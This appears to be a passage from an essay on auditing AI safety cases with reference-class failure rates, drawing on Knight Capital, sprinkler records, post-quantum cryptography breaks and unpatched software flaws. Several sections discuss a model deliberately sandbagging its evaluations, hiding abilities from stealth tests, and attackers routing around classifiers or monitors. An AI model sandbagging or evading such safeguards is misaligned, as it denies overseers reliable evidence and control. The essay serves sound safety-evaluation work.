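Even a fuller record of sabotage by employees would need careful interpretation, because the number of incidents per year depends on both how many employees want to do harm and how often oversight stops those who try. Few employees want to sabotage their company, so a record with no incidents may be weak evidence that oversight works. Google DeepMind's case is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, so the relevant rate is the share of attempts that succeed. That share is much harder to find, because companies may never learn of successful attempts and have little reason to publish failed ones.

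### Claims the case leaves unstated

Test results for a safeguard usually come with the assumption that the safeguard is switched on wherever the case needs it. The auditor can find such assumptions by following a single demand on the safeguard through the system and asking what has to be true at each step. For a monitoring tool, the system must record the activity, the tool must read that record, someone must see the alert, and that person must know what to do and have the authority to do it.

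Many of these steps can go wrong in one morning, as they did at Knight Capital. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, reports that in July 2012 the firm installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

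The eighth server still held an old trading function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. As a safeguard, the function had once used a count of completed trades to determine when to stop. In 2005 the firm moved the count to another part of the system and never retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, new orders triggered the old function on the eighth server, and it traded without a limit, producing 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

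Other safeguards also had no effect. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's main risk monitor depended on people watching it and did not display the limits.

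A safety case for Knight's trading system could have listed a stopping rule, error messages, a position limit and a risk monitor. To audit it, someone would have had to add the unstated claims and check each one:

- Every server runs the approved code.
- Staff retest a safeguard whenever they change code that it depends on.
- Somebody reads the error messages before trading starts.
- The system stops trading when an account reaches its limit.

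Claims of this kind are easy to turn into rates. The auditor can ask what fraction of servers run the approved version, what fraction of alerts get a response within an hour, or how many days in the past year the safeguard was off. The results can change the overall figure considerably. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests in tests, covers 98% of the traffic and is running 99.5% of the time:

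0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

It then misses about 3.5% of harmful requests, not the 1% suggested by the test result. Even this figure assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic. Attackers who discover the uncovered 2% will send their requests that way, so coverage should be measured on the traffic they would choose. A small gap in coverage can be enough to cause a failure, as at Knight Capital, where seven of the eight servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth caused the loss.

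Google DeepMind's case contains an unstated claim of this sort, that its oversight will be in place wherever people use the model. The company acknowledged that economic incentives might lead a developer to oversee AI systems less strictly than it oversees employees. The reviewers suggested limiting the case to a named environment with named oversight mechanisms, so that it no longer applies if any of them is missing. Google's 2026 framework partly addresses this by allowing risk assessments to consider the chance that safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", though it does not require a figure for any of these.

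### Claims that can't become rates

Some claims have no obvious failure rate because they describe what a model is unable to do. A model either has top human-level stealth or it doesn't, so there is no series of demands over which to count failures. The auditor can instead use a failure rate for the evidence. Of the models that failed similar tests, this is the share that later turned out to have the ability, once someone gave them better tools or tried harder to draw it out. Researchers can measure it by retesting old models.

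The number of tests can overstate the evidence. Google DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks the abilities the tests measured, and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. A record of past tests could help estimate the gap between those verdicts.

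A claim that harm *requires* some condition can be restated as a proportion. For skilled concealment, the auditor would calculate what share of all known incidents above the severity threshold involved it. If the share were 95%, the requirement would be a fair rule of thumb with known exceptions, and the safety case could no longer rest on the assumption that harm without skilled concealment is impossible.

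Other claims are choices that no record can settle, such as whether severe harm should start at 100 deaths or 1,000, or how much risk is tolerable. The auditor should note who made each choice and whether a stricter one would change the conclusion.

The remaining claims have no useful record, such as the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on its tests. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation, and the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out. A developer could check part of this claim by training some models to sandbag and counting how many its methods catch, though these models may be easier to catch than one that learned to sandbag by itself.

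Until someone produces such evidence, the auditor should neither invent a probability nor accept the claim as true. The auditor should instead write the assumption into the conclusion, making the safety claim conditional on the model not having sandbagged. Whoever decides on deployment can then see that the outside view provides no evidence for it, and can ask for other evidence or safeguards that would work even if the assumption were false.

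## Choosing the reference class

After restating a claim as a failure rate, the auditor looks for past cases to compare it with. Suppose a developer claims that its classifier, a program that screens what users ask a model, blocks 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons. The classifier is a content filter, a piece of security software, a safety device that has to act when called on, and a safeguard on a language model. Each of these groups has a different failure rate.

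### One case, many base rates

Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. If 3 of 100 cases in one class failed and 40 of 100 in another, the base rates are 3% and 40%. Both counts are correct, but they don't determine which rate applies to a new case that belongs to both classes.

An obvious answer is to use the narrowest class available. The cases in a narrow class are more alike, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class of all contains only the classifier itself, which has no record yet. A short record is weak evidence even when it is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider someone who starts with no view about how often a method of building software succeeds, and then sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*:

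Chance that the next attempt succeeds = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that every probability is the prediction of a model people have constructed, so the reference class problem is not really a problem. That may settle whether an event has one true probability, but an auditor still has to choose a model and defend it. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools help people who make many predictions at once but can't solve the problem for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping drivers best predicted accidents, but an auditor can't run that kind of check with one safety case.

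### How far the classes can disagree

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* by Freitas-Groff collects estimates of AI catastrophe that vary widely across reference classes. For known threats such as asteroids and supernovae, the average chance of human extinction over 50 years is about 0.005%. For past inventions that people found threatening, it is about 4%, even though none of them caused extinction. That figure depends heavily on what Freitas-Groff assumed before counting any inventions. Estimates based on product defects, including car recalls and drug withdrawals, range from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%.

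The choice of class can greatly change the rate even when the data stay the same. About half of the species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only species in the class, the rate is 50%. But humans are also one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others caused, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. For the 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.11%. Which figure to use for AI depends on whether AI is more like humans in particular or like clever animals in general, and more fossils would not settle that.

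Averaging the classes doesn't remove the problem. Across all of them, Freitas-Groff's weighted average for extinction within 50 years is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.032% using the geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The reason is easier to see with two classes, one with a rate of 10% and the other 0.001%:

- Arithmetic mean: (10% + 0.001%) / 2 ≈ 5%
- Geometric mean: √(10% × 0.001%) = 0.1%

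The highest rate dominates the arithmetic mean, while a single tiny rate can greatly lower the geometric mean. A rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. An auditor who has to average should usually prefer the arithmetic mean, because it doesn't let one very favourable class cancel out a worrying one. Reporting each class separately is better still.

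### Similarities that matter

Finding the right class "involves both art and science" even for roads and railways, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Software engineers have had the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building computerised flight controls, and say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. More than 30 years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists principled ways of selecting and combining data as an open problem.

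*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) offers a workable test of similarity. Two products are similar if an assessor who has seen neither in operation would not expect either to be more reliable than the other. They don't have to turn out equally reliable. If the assessor would expect one to be more reliable, the comparison is biased, and the auditor can at least say in which direction.

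For safeguards, six questions are likely to reveal most of these biases:

- Is someone trying to get past the safeguard, and can they change their approach when it stops them? A failure rate from a safeguard with no adversary will usually be too low for one that has an adversary.
- How new is the design? Engineers have had time to find and fix the faults in an old one.
- Can the operator test it under realistic conditions? If not, some faults will stay hidden until a real demand.
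- How much upkeep does it need? A safeguard that needs new data every month has more chances to lapse than one that needs an inspection every year.
- Could one weakness affect many cases in the class? Ten filters built on the same language model may be closer to one case than to ten.
- Who pays when the safeguard blocks something harmless, and who suffers when it misses something harmful? An operator who bears only the first cost has a reason to weaken it.

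Superficial features are easier to match. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. It originally compared text and eight features, such as technology type, industry and kind of user. None of the eight recorded a product's safeguards. After 21 people familiar with AI tried the system, the researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards and failure modes.

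A language model rated the expanded system's recommendations above a generic baseline's in 91.4% of pairs. However, the researchers had also trained the system on a language model's relevance ratings. The result therefore shows that the system finds incidents a language model rates as relevant. It does not show that those incidents predict what will go wrong. The six questions above have not been shown to select predictive incidents either, so an auditor should treat them as a checklist rather than a formula.

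### Choosing before looking

An auditor who already knows the failure rates can easily find reasons to prefer the class with the convenient one. The order of work makes this harder:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns failure on demand, bypass or lapse, since a class may be a good match for one and a poor match for another.
2. List the candidate classes, with rules for which cases belong in each, before looking up any rates. Ask both the developer and a critic of the safety case for suggestions.
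3. Answer the six questions for each class, and write down whether its rate is likely to be too high or too low.
4. Have someone else collect the records and calculate the rates.
5. Report the rate for every class on the list, including those that turned out to be inconvenient or to have no usable data. Explain any weights, and mark any class added later.

Auditors often know roughly how well a familiar safeguard works, so they can't choose a reference class completely blind. A written list of the classes they considered still lets a reader see which ones they dropped.

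In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong tested a procedure with a similar division of labour. Experts listed past situations like the one in question and rated how similar they were, and an administrator turned the ratings into a forecast. Across eight conflicts, these forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used unaided judgement. The experts were predicting people's decisions, not failure rates, and the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a separate administrator.

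There is also some evidence for using a whole class instead of a few memorable cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, a study of private-equity investments, found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew.

### Comparing a classifier with other safeguards

The classifier that screens for weapons requests faces determined adversaries, who can open new accounts and see immediately whether an attempt worked. The developer can test it on known attacks but not on attacks invented next year, so it needs regular retraining. If the developer built it from the same kind of model it protects, the same disguised request may fool both. False alarms drive away paying customers, while the harm from a miss would fall mostly on other people.

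No other safeguard shares all of these features. The table compares four candidates, including industrial trips, which shut down a plant automatically when a reading such as pressure passes a limit.

| Reference class | What the match gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Senders adapt, filters need constant updates, and false alarms annoy users | One missed message does little harm, and users report the spam they receive |
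| Cryptographic schemes | Skilled attackers need only one method that works, and they can share it | Mathematicians can define exactly what counts as a break, and a scheme can stay the same for decades |
| Industrial trips | A miss can be catastrophic, and false alarms tempt operators to switch the trip off | Nobody is trying to fool the trip, and many failures come from worn or faulty hardware |
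| Earlier AI safeguards | The technology, the attackers and the developer's incentives are much the same | The records cover only a few years, designs change quickly, and researchers may publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones |

The record of spam filters could be too favourable, because their operators learn quickly about mistakes from users' complaints, whereas someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it. It could also be too unfavourable, because operators can let some spam through to avoid losing real mail. Spam filters are probably more useful for estimating how quickly a filter gets worse when nobody updates it.

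An auditor who uses cryptography as the reference class also has to decide which schemes to count. The class could include every published scheme, or only those that standards bodies adopted after years of public attempts to break them. The adopted schemes should have a much better record, because the weak ones dropped out along the way. A new classifier has not been through that process, so it is more like a newly published scheme. A developer who compares the classifier with adopted standards is crediting it with scrutiny it has not had.

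Industrial trips are a poor guide to bypass, but even a poorly matched reference class can set a lower bound. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues) describes a Swedish official who in 2004 had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants when no other country had carried out such a programme. The official proposed using the cost risks of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, assuming that decommissioning's would be higher, and adjusting the estimate as more information came in.

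An auditor could use trips in the same way. If well-maintained trips fail more often than the developer says its classifier will, the claim is hard to believe, because the classifier also faces attackers. The trip failure rate isn't a strict lower bound, since software doesn't wear out the way valves do. Trips are a better match for lapse, because a plant manager losing production to false alarms has much the same temptation as a developer losing customers to them.

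Earlier AI safeguards should get the most weight when estimating the risk of bypass. The auditor has to decide whether to count only separate classifiers or also models trained to refuse dangerous requests. Including both gives more data on attackers but mixes different designs.

The auditor often won't need exact weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier AI safeguards miss 20% of harmful requests, spam filters 5% and trips 1%. If the safety case requires a miss rate of 0.1%, every class counts against it, and the choice between them hardly matters. If it requires 3%, only the trips support it. The auditor should then report that the developer's argument depends on the one class with no adversary.

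### Whether advanced AI has a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, so governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. They describe a spectrum that starts with coin tosses, where past tosses are a very good guide to the next one. For car accidents, using a different set of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. A country's exit from the eurozone is harder to predict, because a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. AI extinction is harder still because, in their view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

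Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. No comparable theory connects small AI incidents to large ones.

A common reply is that people exaggerate how unusual their own situation is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate out of ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. For all 59 projects that scored at least seven, the researchers found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave the top score to a project using standard warehouse software because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other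 sites.

This is a good reason to doubt a developer who says its monitoring system is too new to compare with anything. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because finding a precedent for warehouse software doesn't make one more likely for human extinction. They seem to be right about extinction, and Freitas-Groff's hundredfold gap between averages supports them. But they also say that uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that what matters is the similarity of the processes behind the events. By that standard, a classifier is much easier to compare with past cases than extinction is, since people have been trying to get past filters for decades.

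Comparisons between industries face a further objection. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue, one speaker argues that Kahneman generalised across cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, while the speaker's opponent generalises across processes that work quite differently. Students' theses are indeed much more alike than a pressure trip and a classifier are.

In *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2013) answers a similar complaint about railways. Each railway is physically unique, but railways' cost overruns and demand shortfalls follow such similar patterns that the record of one group predicts the next. His answer depends on data from many completed projects. Until someone shows that another industry's failure rates predict those of AI safeguards, an auditor should give the industry's rates less weight than the records of AI safeguards.

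### Analogies that pass for reference classes

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists what people use the term for, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for bias by intuition and distrusting ideas that sound strange. His impression is that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The research that supports reference classes then makes the other methods seem more credible, even though it didn't test them.

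Kokotajlo still endorses reference classes, but he expects them to include more cases, and more closely similar ones, than analogies do. One reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term, and that people should instead say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice "very sensible", though he stood by his original proposal.

An auditor can follow the moderate advice by calling a comparison a reference class only after counting its cases, including those where nothing went wrong. Until then, it is an analogy. CrowdStrike and Knight Capital are analogies, and so is cryptography until someone lists the schemes and counts those that attackers broke. Analogies can still suggest ways for a safeguard to fail, but they don't provide a failure rate.

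An advocate can also choose among genuine reference classes, and an opponent can respond with different ones. Critics call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. This answer works better for safeguards than for catastrophes. If a developer can justify its figure only by comparing a classifier with industrial trips, a reader can see that the comparison leaves out attackers. When someone estimates the risk of catastrophe from extinctions of large animals, it is much less obvious whether the right class is humans, apes or primates.

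### Precedents for the parts

Defenders of outside-view audits can argue that the safeguards against an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the catastrophe itself doesn't. Flyvbjerg and colleagues similarly advise managers who can't find a comparable project to break theirs into parts and find precedents for those. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to AI risk. It divides a scenario into steps, uses historical rates, case studies and expert advice to estimate a baseline for each step without language models, and then estimates how much language models would add. According to the paper, this works differently for loss of control over AI, which has no baseline without AI.

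Engineers have long calculated the reliability of mechanical and electronic systems from the records of their parts. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this method works less well for software. The model of how the parts fit together usually comes from the design, so it omits whatever the designers overlooked. The parts may also fail together, even when different teams built them, because some inputs are hard for every part.

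This can change the result a great deal. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would both miss only 0.01% if their failures were independent. Suppose instead that each filter misses half of the hardest 2% of requests and catches everything else. Each still misses 1% overall, but the share that both miss is:

2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%

That is 50 times more than the independent calculation gives. An auditor could try to estimate the overlap from earlier pairs of filters, but would then have to choose a reference class for pairs, and there are probably fewer records of pairs than of single filters.

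Precedents for the parts of a safety case aren't enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because they don't cover how the safeguards fail together or what happens after someone gets past all of them. They can still be enough to reject the case. If the case depends on a classifier that misses one request in 1,000, and comparable classifiers have missed one in ten, the auditor can ask for much stronger evidence without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

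## Failure records of safeguards in other industries

Fire services, cryptographers and software developers record how often safeguards failed and how often they could have failed. None of these safeguards closely resembles an AI classifier, so the reasons for the failures are often more useful than the rates.

### Fire sprinklers

Sprinklers are fairly easy to score because every fire large enough to set them off tests them. NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, reports that from 2015 to 2019 sprinklers operated in 92% of such fires in buildings that had them, and controlled the fire in 96% of those. They therefore controlled about 88% of the fires (0.92 × 0.96 ≈ 0.88). An earlier fact sheet from the association, NFPA (2017), also gives 88%, so the rate seems fairly stable.

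The fact sheet divides the other 12% into 8% of fires where the sprinklers never came on and 4% where they came on but did not control the fire. When they never came on, the reasons were:

- Someone had shut the system off: 59%
- Someone intervened by hand and defeated the system: 17%
- Lack of maintenance: 10%
- Damaged components: 7%
- The wrong type of system for the fire: 7%

Damaged components therefore account for about one failure in every 180 fires, and shut-off systems for about one in every 21. Most of the 8% failure rate comes from lapses, such as leaving systems shut off, rather than from equipment failing on demand.

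People may have had a good reason to shut the system off, such as routine inspection or maintenance (NFPA Journal, 2012). According to the fire-protection company Koorsen, a review of the research found that shut-offs explained 33% to 100% of failures to operate, depending on the study.

When sprinklers came on but didn't control the fire, the most common reason (51%) was that the water did not reach it, even though the system worked as built. This is close to bypass, except that nobody planned it.

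Reliability also depends on the type of sprinkler. In the 2012 figures, wet-pipe systems, which keep water in the pipes, worked in 89% of fires. Dry-pipe systems, which hold air until a sprinkler opens and so suit buildings where water might freeze, worked in 76%. Dry-pipe systems failed more than twice as often, so a base rate for all sprinklers would overstate their reliability.

A safeguard's measured reliability can depend as much on how failure is defined as on the equipment. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) puts the reliability of sprinklers in England at 94%, based on fires from 2011/12 to 2015/16. Sprinklers did not come on in 1,316 fires, and fire services recorded a reason for 879 of these. The report counts only 57 as cases where the sprinklers should have worked. It leaves out 18 where the system was off, which count as failures in the American figures, and 370 where the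 fire was in a part of the building that the sprinklers did not cover.

A manufacturer may reasonably exclude those 370 fires, but a building's occupants mostly care whether water reaches the fire. An auditor must similarly decide which cases to exclude when assessing an AI filter. If the claim in the safety case is that the filter screens all of a model's traffic, any traffic it doesn't cover should count as a failure. If the claim is only that the filter works where the developer has installed it, uncovered traffic belongs under a separate claim.

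The English data also lack a recorded reason for the other 437 fires. If the same share of these were real failures, the total would rise from 57 to about 85.

Sprinkler records are biased in both directions. A sprinkler may put out a small fire before anyone calls the fire service, so some successes are never recorded. But when a sprinkler doesn't come on, someone has to judge whether the fire was large enough to set it off. If they decide it was too small, the case isn't counted as a failure, even if the sprinkler was faulty.

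### How testing changes the rate

A closed sprinkler valve can go unnoticed until someone checks it or a fire starts. Many faults stay hidden in the same way in equipment that sits idle most of the time, such as a blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals an offshore oil well when the crew lose control of it. The time between tests of such equipment can matter as much as how often it breaks.

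Engineers estimate the effect with a formula that appears in Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*:

Average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults that stay hidden until a test, and T is the time between tests. A fault can appear at any point between two tests. On average it appears halfway through, so the safeguard is out of action for half the interval. Both values must use the same unit of time. (Chambers gives λ per year and T in hours, so one of them needs converting.)

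Suppose a safeguard develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years:

- With a test every year: 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1%
- With a test every five years: 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 5%

The equipment is identical in both cases, but it is five times as likely to fail when someone needs it. If staff carry out every yearly test six months late, the figure is 1.5%. An auditor should therefore take T from the dates in the maintenance log instead of the schedule in the safety case.

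The formula is an approximation that works when λ × T is small. If faults arrive at random at a constant rate, the exact expression is:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For tests every five years, this gives 4.8%, so the simple version is close enough. For tests every 50 years, it gives 37%, while the simple version gives 50%.

A more serious problem is that both versions assume perfect testing. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and these stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years:

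0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (0.02 × 10 / 2) = 0.9% + 1% = 1.9%

The tenth of the faults that the test misses contributes more to the risk than the nine-tenths it finds.

Testing a safeguard can also leave it switched off. If staff forget to switch it back on after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test, it is off for an extra 1% of the time. Testing more often doesn't reduce this, because each test is another chance to forget. To reduce it, staff have to check after each test that the safeguard is back on.

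Using the average also assumes that demands on the safeguard arrive at random times, as fires do. Just before a five-yearly test, the chance that the safeguard has failed is nearly 10%, twice the average. An attacker who knows the schedule could choose to strike then.

The formula is harder to apply to people. Chambers treats an operator's chance of error on a task as the human equivalent of probability of failure on demand, but says it is difficult to establish whether operators keep performing as well as originally estimated. An AI developer that relies on staff to review alerts has the same problem. The developer could add known bad examples to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, though reviewers who expect the examples may be more careful than usual.

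### Broken cryptographic schemes

Unlike sprinklers, cryptographic schemes face opponents who try to defeat them, and cryptographers publish both their designs and their attacks. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the submissions that researchers had publicly broken by 1 November 2023.

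Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if an attack on its smallest proposed version is known to need less computation than finding the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. If the published estimates leave this unclear, the scheme counts as unbroken.

| Group of submissions | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 33 of 69 (48%) |
| Those still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
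| Those NIST chose for round 2 | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Unbroken submissions that NIST did not choose | 2 of 20 (10%) |

A scheme can count as "broken" even if no attacker could defeat it in practice. An attack on EMBLEM would take an estimated 2¹²¹ operations, which is far more than anyone could perform but still below the required security level. By contrast, researchers broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core, weeks after NIST chose SIKE for round 4.

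The risk of a break was highest at the start. Researchers broke 21 of the 69 submissions (30%) during round 1, which ended in January 2019. Bernstein mentions a similar estimate for the earlier competition that produced AES, in which researchers broke about a third of the 15 submissions within 12 months. Researchers broke a quarter of the 48 submissions that survived round 1 in the nearly five years after that round, or about 6% a year. Surviving a year of public attack is a good sign, but it doesn't justify claiming that a scheme will almost certainly hold.

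Surprisingly, the schemes NIST chose did worse than the unbroken ones it dropped. If NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, and each scheme's chance of being broken were independent, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure. Being chosen may also attract more attackers.

Some of the difference may also come from related designs failing together. One line of attack broke four of NIST's choices, and another broke two more. Counting each group as a single scheme gives 6 broken out of 24, or 25%. That figure is too low, because some of the unbroken schemes are also closely related and should be merged.

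The study covers all 69 submissions, which limits selection bias, and lists the attack behind each break, so anyone can check it. This matters because Bernstein helped design several of the submissions and has criticised NIST for years. A larger bias comes from secret attacks, which nobody can count, so the true failure rates could be much higher.

The count also covers only the designs, not the software that people run. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein notes that the reference software for Kyber, one of NIST's choices, needed three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run. Kyber still counts as unbroken. Bernstein adds that cryptographers keep finding attacks that each slightly weaken lattice schemes, the family that includes Kyber. A record that marks each design only as broken or unbroken doesn't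 show this gradual loss of security until a scheme is broken.

### Cryptography since 2023

Bernstein's count ends before AI models were much help in attacking cryptographic schemes. A newer NIST competition, for signature schemes only, shows how that has changed. It began with 40 schemes and had 14 left after round 1, according to PQShield, a cryptography company. In May 2026, NIST announced nine for round 3, including a lattice scheme called HAWK (NIST, 2026).

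The digital signature scheme HAWK was published in December 2022, according to the timeline in Saarinen (2026), *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. It had been open to attack for more than three and a half years when, on 28 July 2026, two researchers at Anthropic released an attack that an AI model had helped to find. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret key by solving a much smaller problem than its designers had assumed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack roughly halves the size of the hardest calculation and withdrew HAWK the next day.

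Experts already knew most of what the attack required. The researcher Van Gent had been working towards a similar attack with a member of the HAWK team and told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that only "one modest step" had been missing. Another of HAWK's designers said that the scheme was less secure than they had hoped but not completely broken. Under Bernstein's rule, HAWK would count as broken only if attacking its smallest version takes fewer computing resources than finding an AES-128 key. For an audit, HAWK's withdrawal may be the better measure of failure, since nobody can safely build on a scheme that its designers have abandoned.

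A month before the successful attack, another group had published one that seemed even more powerful, but they warned that they had not tested its assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with the help of AI models and found that one assumption was wrong. Failure records can therefore include attacks that don't work, so an auditor should check that someone has reproduced an attack before counting it.

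AI has also made some attacks much faster to develop. In a contest that ended in May 2024, researchers tried to break weakened versions of McEliece, an old encryption scheme, each rated by how much work a brute-force attack would take. The hardest version anyone broke was rated 83. In 2026 Saarinen used a method discovered through AI experiments to break one rated 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The method works only for unusual settings and doesn't break the standard version of McEliece.

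Reports of many new attacks do not always provide a failure rate. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports 104 public findings in three days about the candidates in a Chinese competition, including outright breaks of five designs. The failure rate also depends on the total number of designs, since five breaks would be alarming out of 10 but ordinary out of 50.

NIST's main choices have held so far. *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the standards NIST developed from Kyber and Dilithium, both round-2 choices, but the standards themselves remain secure against it.

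These events suggest that rates from 2017 to 2023 understate how quickly attackers can now find weaknesses, but they don't show by how much. AI may also help designers find flaws before they publish, and Saarinen expects security to improve as a result.

### Software flaws left unfixed

Developers may know that a safeguard is defective and still not repair it. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reports them to the people who maintain it. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

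- Flaws reported: 5,087, across 680 projects
- Reports that maintainers had acknowledged: 3,635
- Flaws that maintainers had patched: 629

About 88% of the reported flaws were therefore unpatched. That figure is a poor measure of lapses in patching, because a flaw reported the day before counts the same as one reported six months earlier.

An older copy of the dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May, according to Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 patches made by November fixed flaws from the May list, 967 of the 1,596 (61%) would still have been unpatched after more than five months.

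Someone could also easily choose a flattering trend from the two dates. Between May and November, the share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one nearly tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of the reports were wrong or unimportant. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger of individual flaws behind the dashboard about five months after the project's April launch. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries. If all of them had been on the May list, at least 722 of the remaining 1,351 flaws (53%) would have been unpatched in November.

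Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers may reasonably leave a minor flaw for later, or decide not to fix one that no attacker could reach.

The records are also inconsistent. When Garrity compared them, the dashboard gave a total of 421 patches and the ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models find serious ones, so neither is a neutral source. An auditor who finds this kind of mismatch in a developer's records should ask for the underlying list before calculating anything.

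A patch ends the lapse only for users who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installations. On the other hand, the unpatched share is probably higher than in ordinary software maintenance, because maintainers received thousands of reports in a few months, many of which no outside firm had checked first. An AI developer could face a similar backlog if researchers used AI to search for ways past its filters.

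### What carries over to AI safeguards

The table puts the main records side by side. The rates measure different things, so comparing their sizes would be a mistake.

| Record | Period | Sample | Rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sprinklers (NFPA Journal) | 2015–2019 | Fires large enough to set off the sprinklers | 12% failed to operate or to control the fire | Small fires that sprinklers put out may go unreported |
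| English sprinklers (*Optimal Sprinkler Report*) | 2011/12–2015/16 | Fires in buildings with sprinklers | 6% failed to operate | Leaves out systems that were off and areas without cover |
| Post-quantum schemes (Bernstein) | 2017–November 2023 | 69 submissions | 48% broken | Omits secret attacks, and related designs fail together |
| Open-source flaws (Anthropic) | To November 2026 | 5,087 reported flaws | 88% unpatched | Many reports were recent, and some were mistaken |

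Lapse is the main problem for sprinklers and, by definition, for reported flaws that nobody has fixed. The main problem for cryptographic designs is bypass, since a mathematical scheme doesn't wear out and can't be left switched off. Software that implements the scheme can have all three problems, and so can an AI filter.

The sprinkler record is useful mainly as a warning about lapse. Building managers have to inspect valves by hand, whereas a developer can test a filter automatically by sending it a request that it ought to block. Software also changes much more often than pipes do, and each change can break something. Suppose one update in 50 silently disables a filter, and the developer updates its system every month. That is 0.24 failures a year:

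- With a test every three months: 0.24 × 0.25 / 2 = 3%
- With a test every hour: 0.24 × (1 / 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.001%

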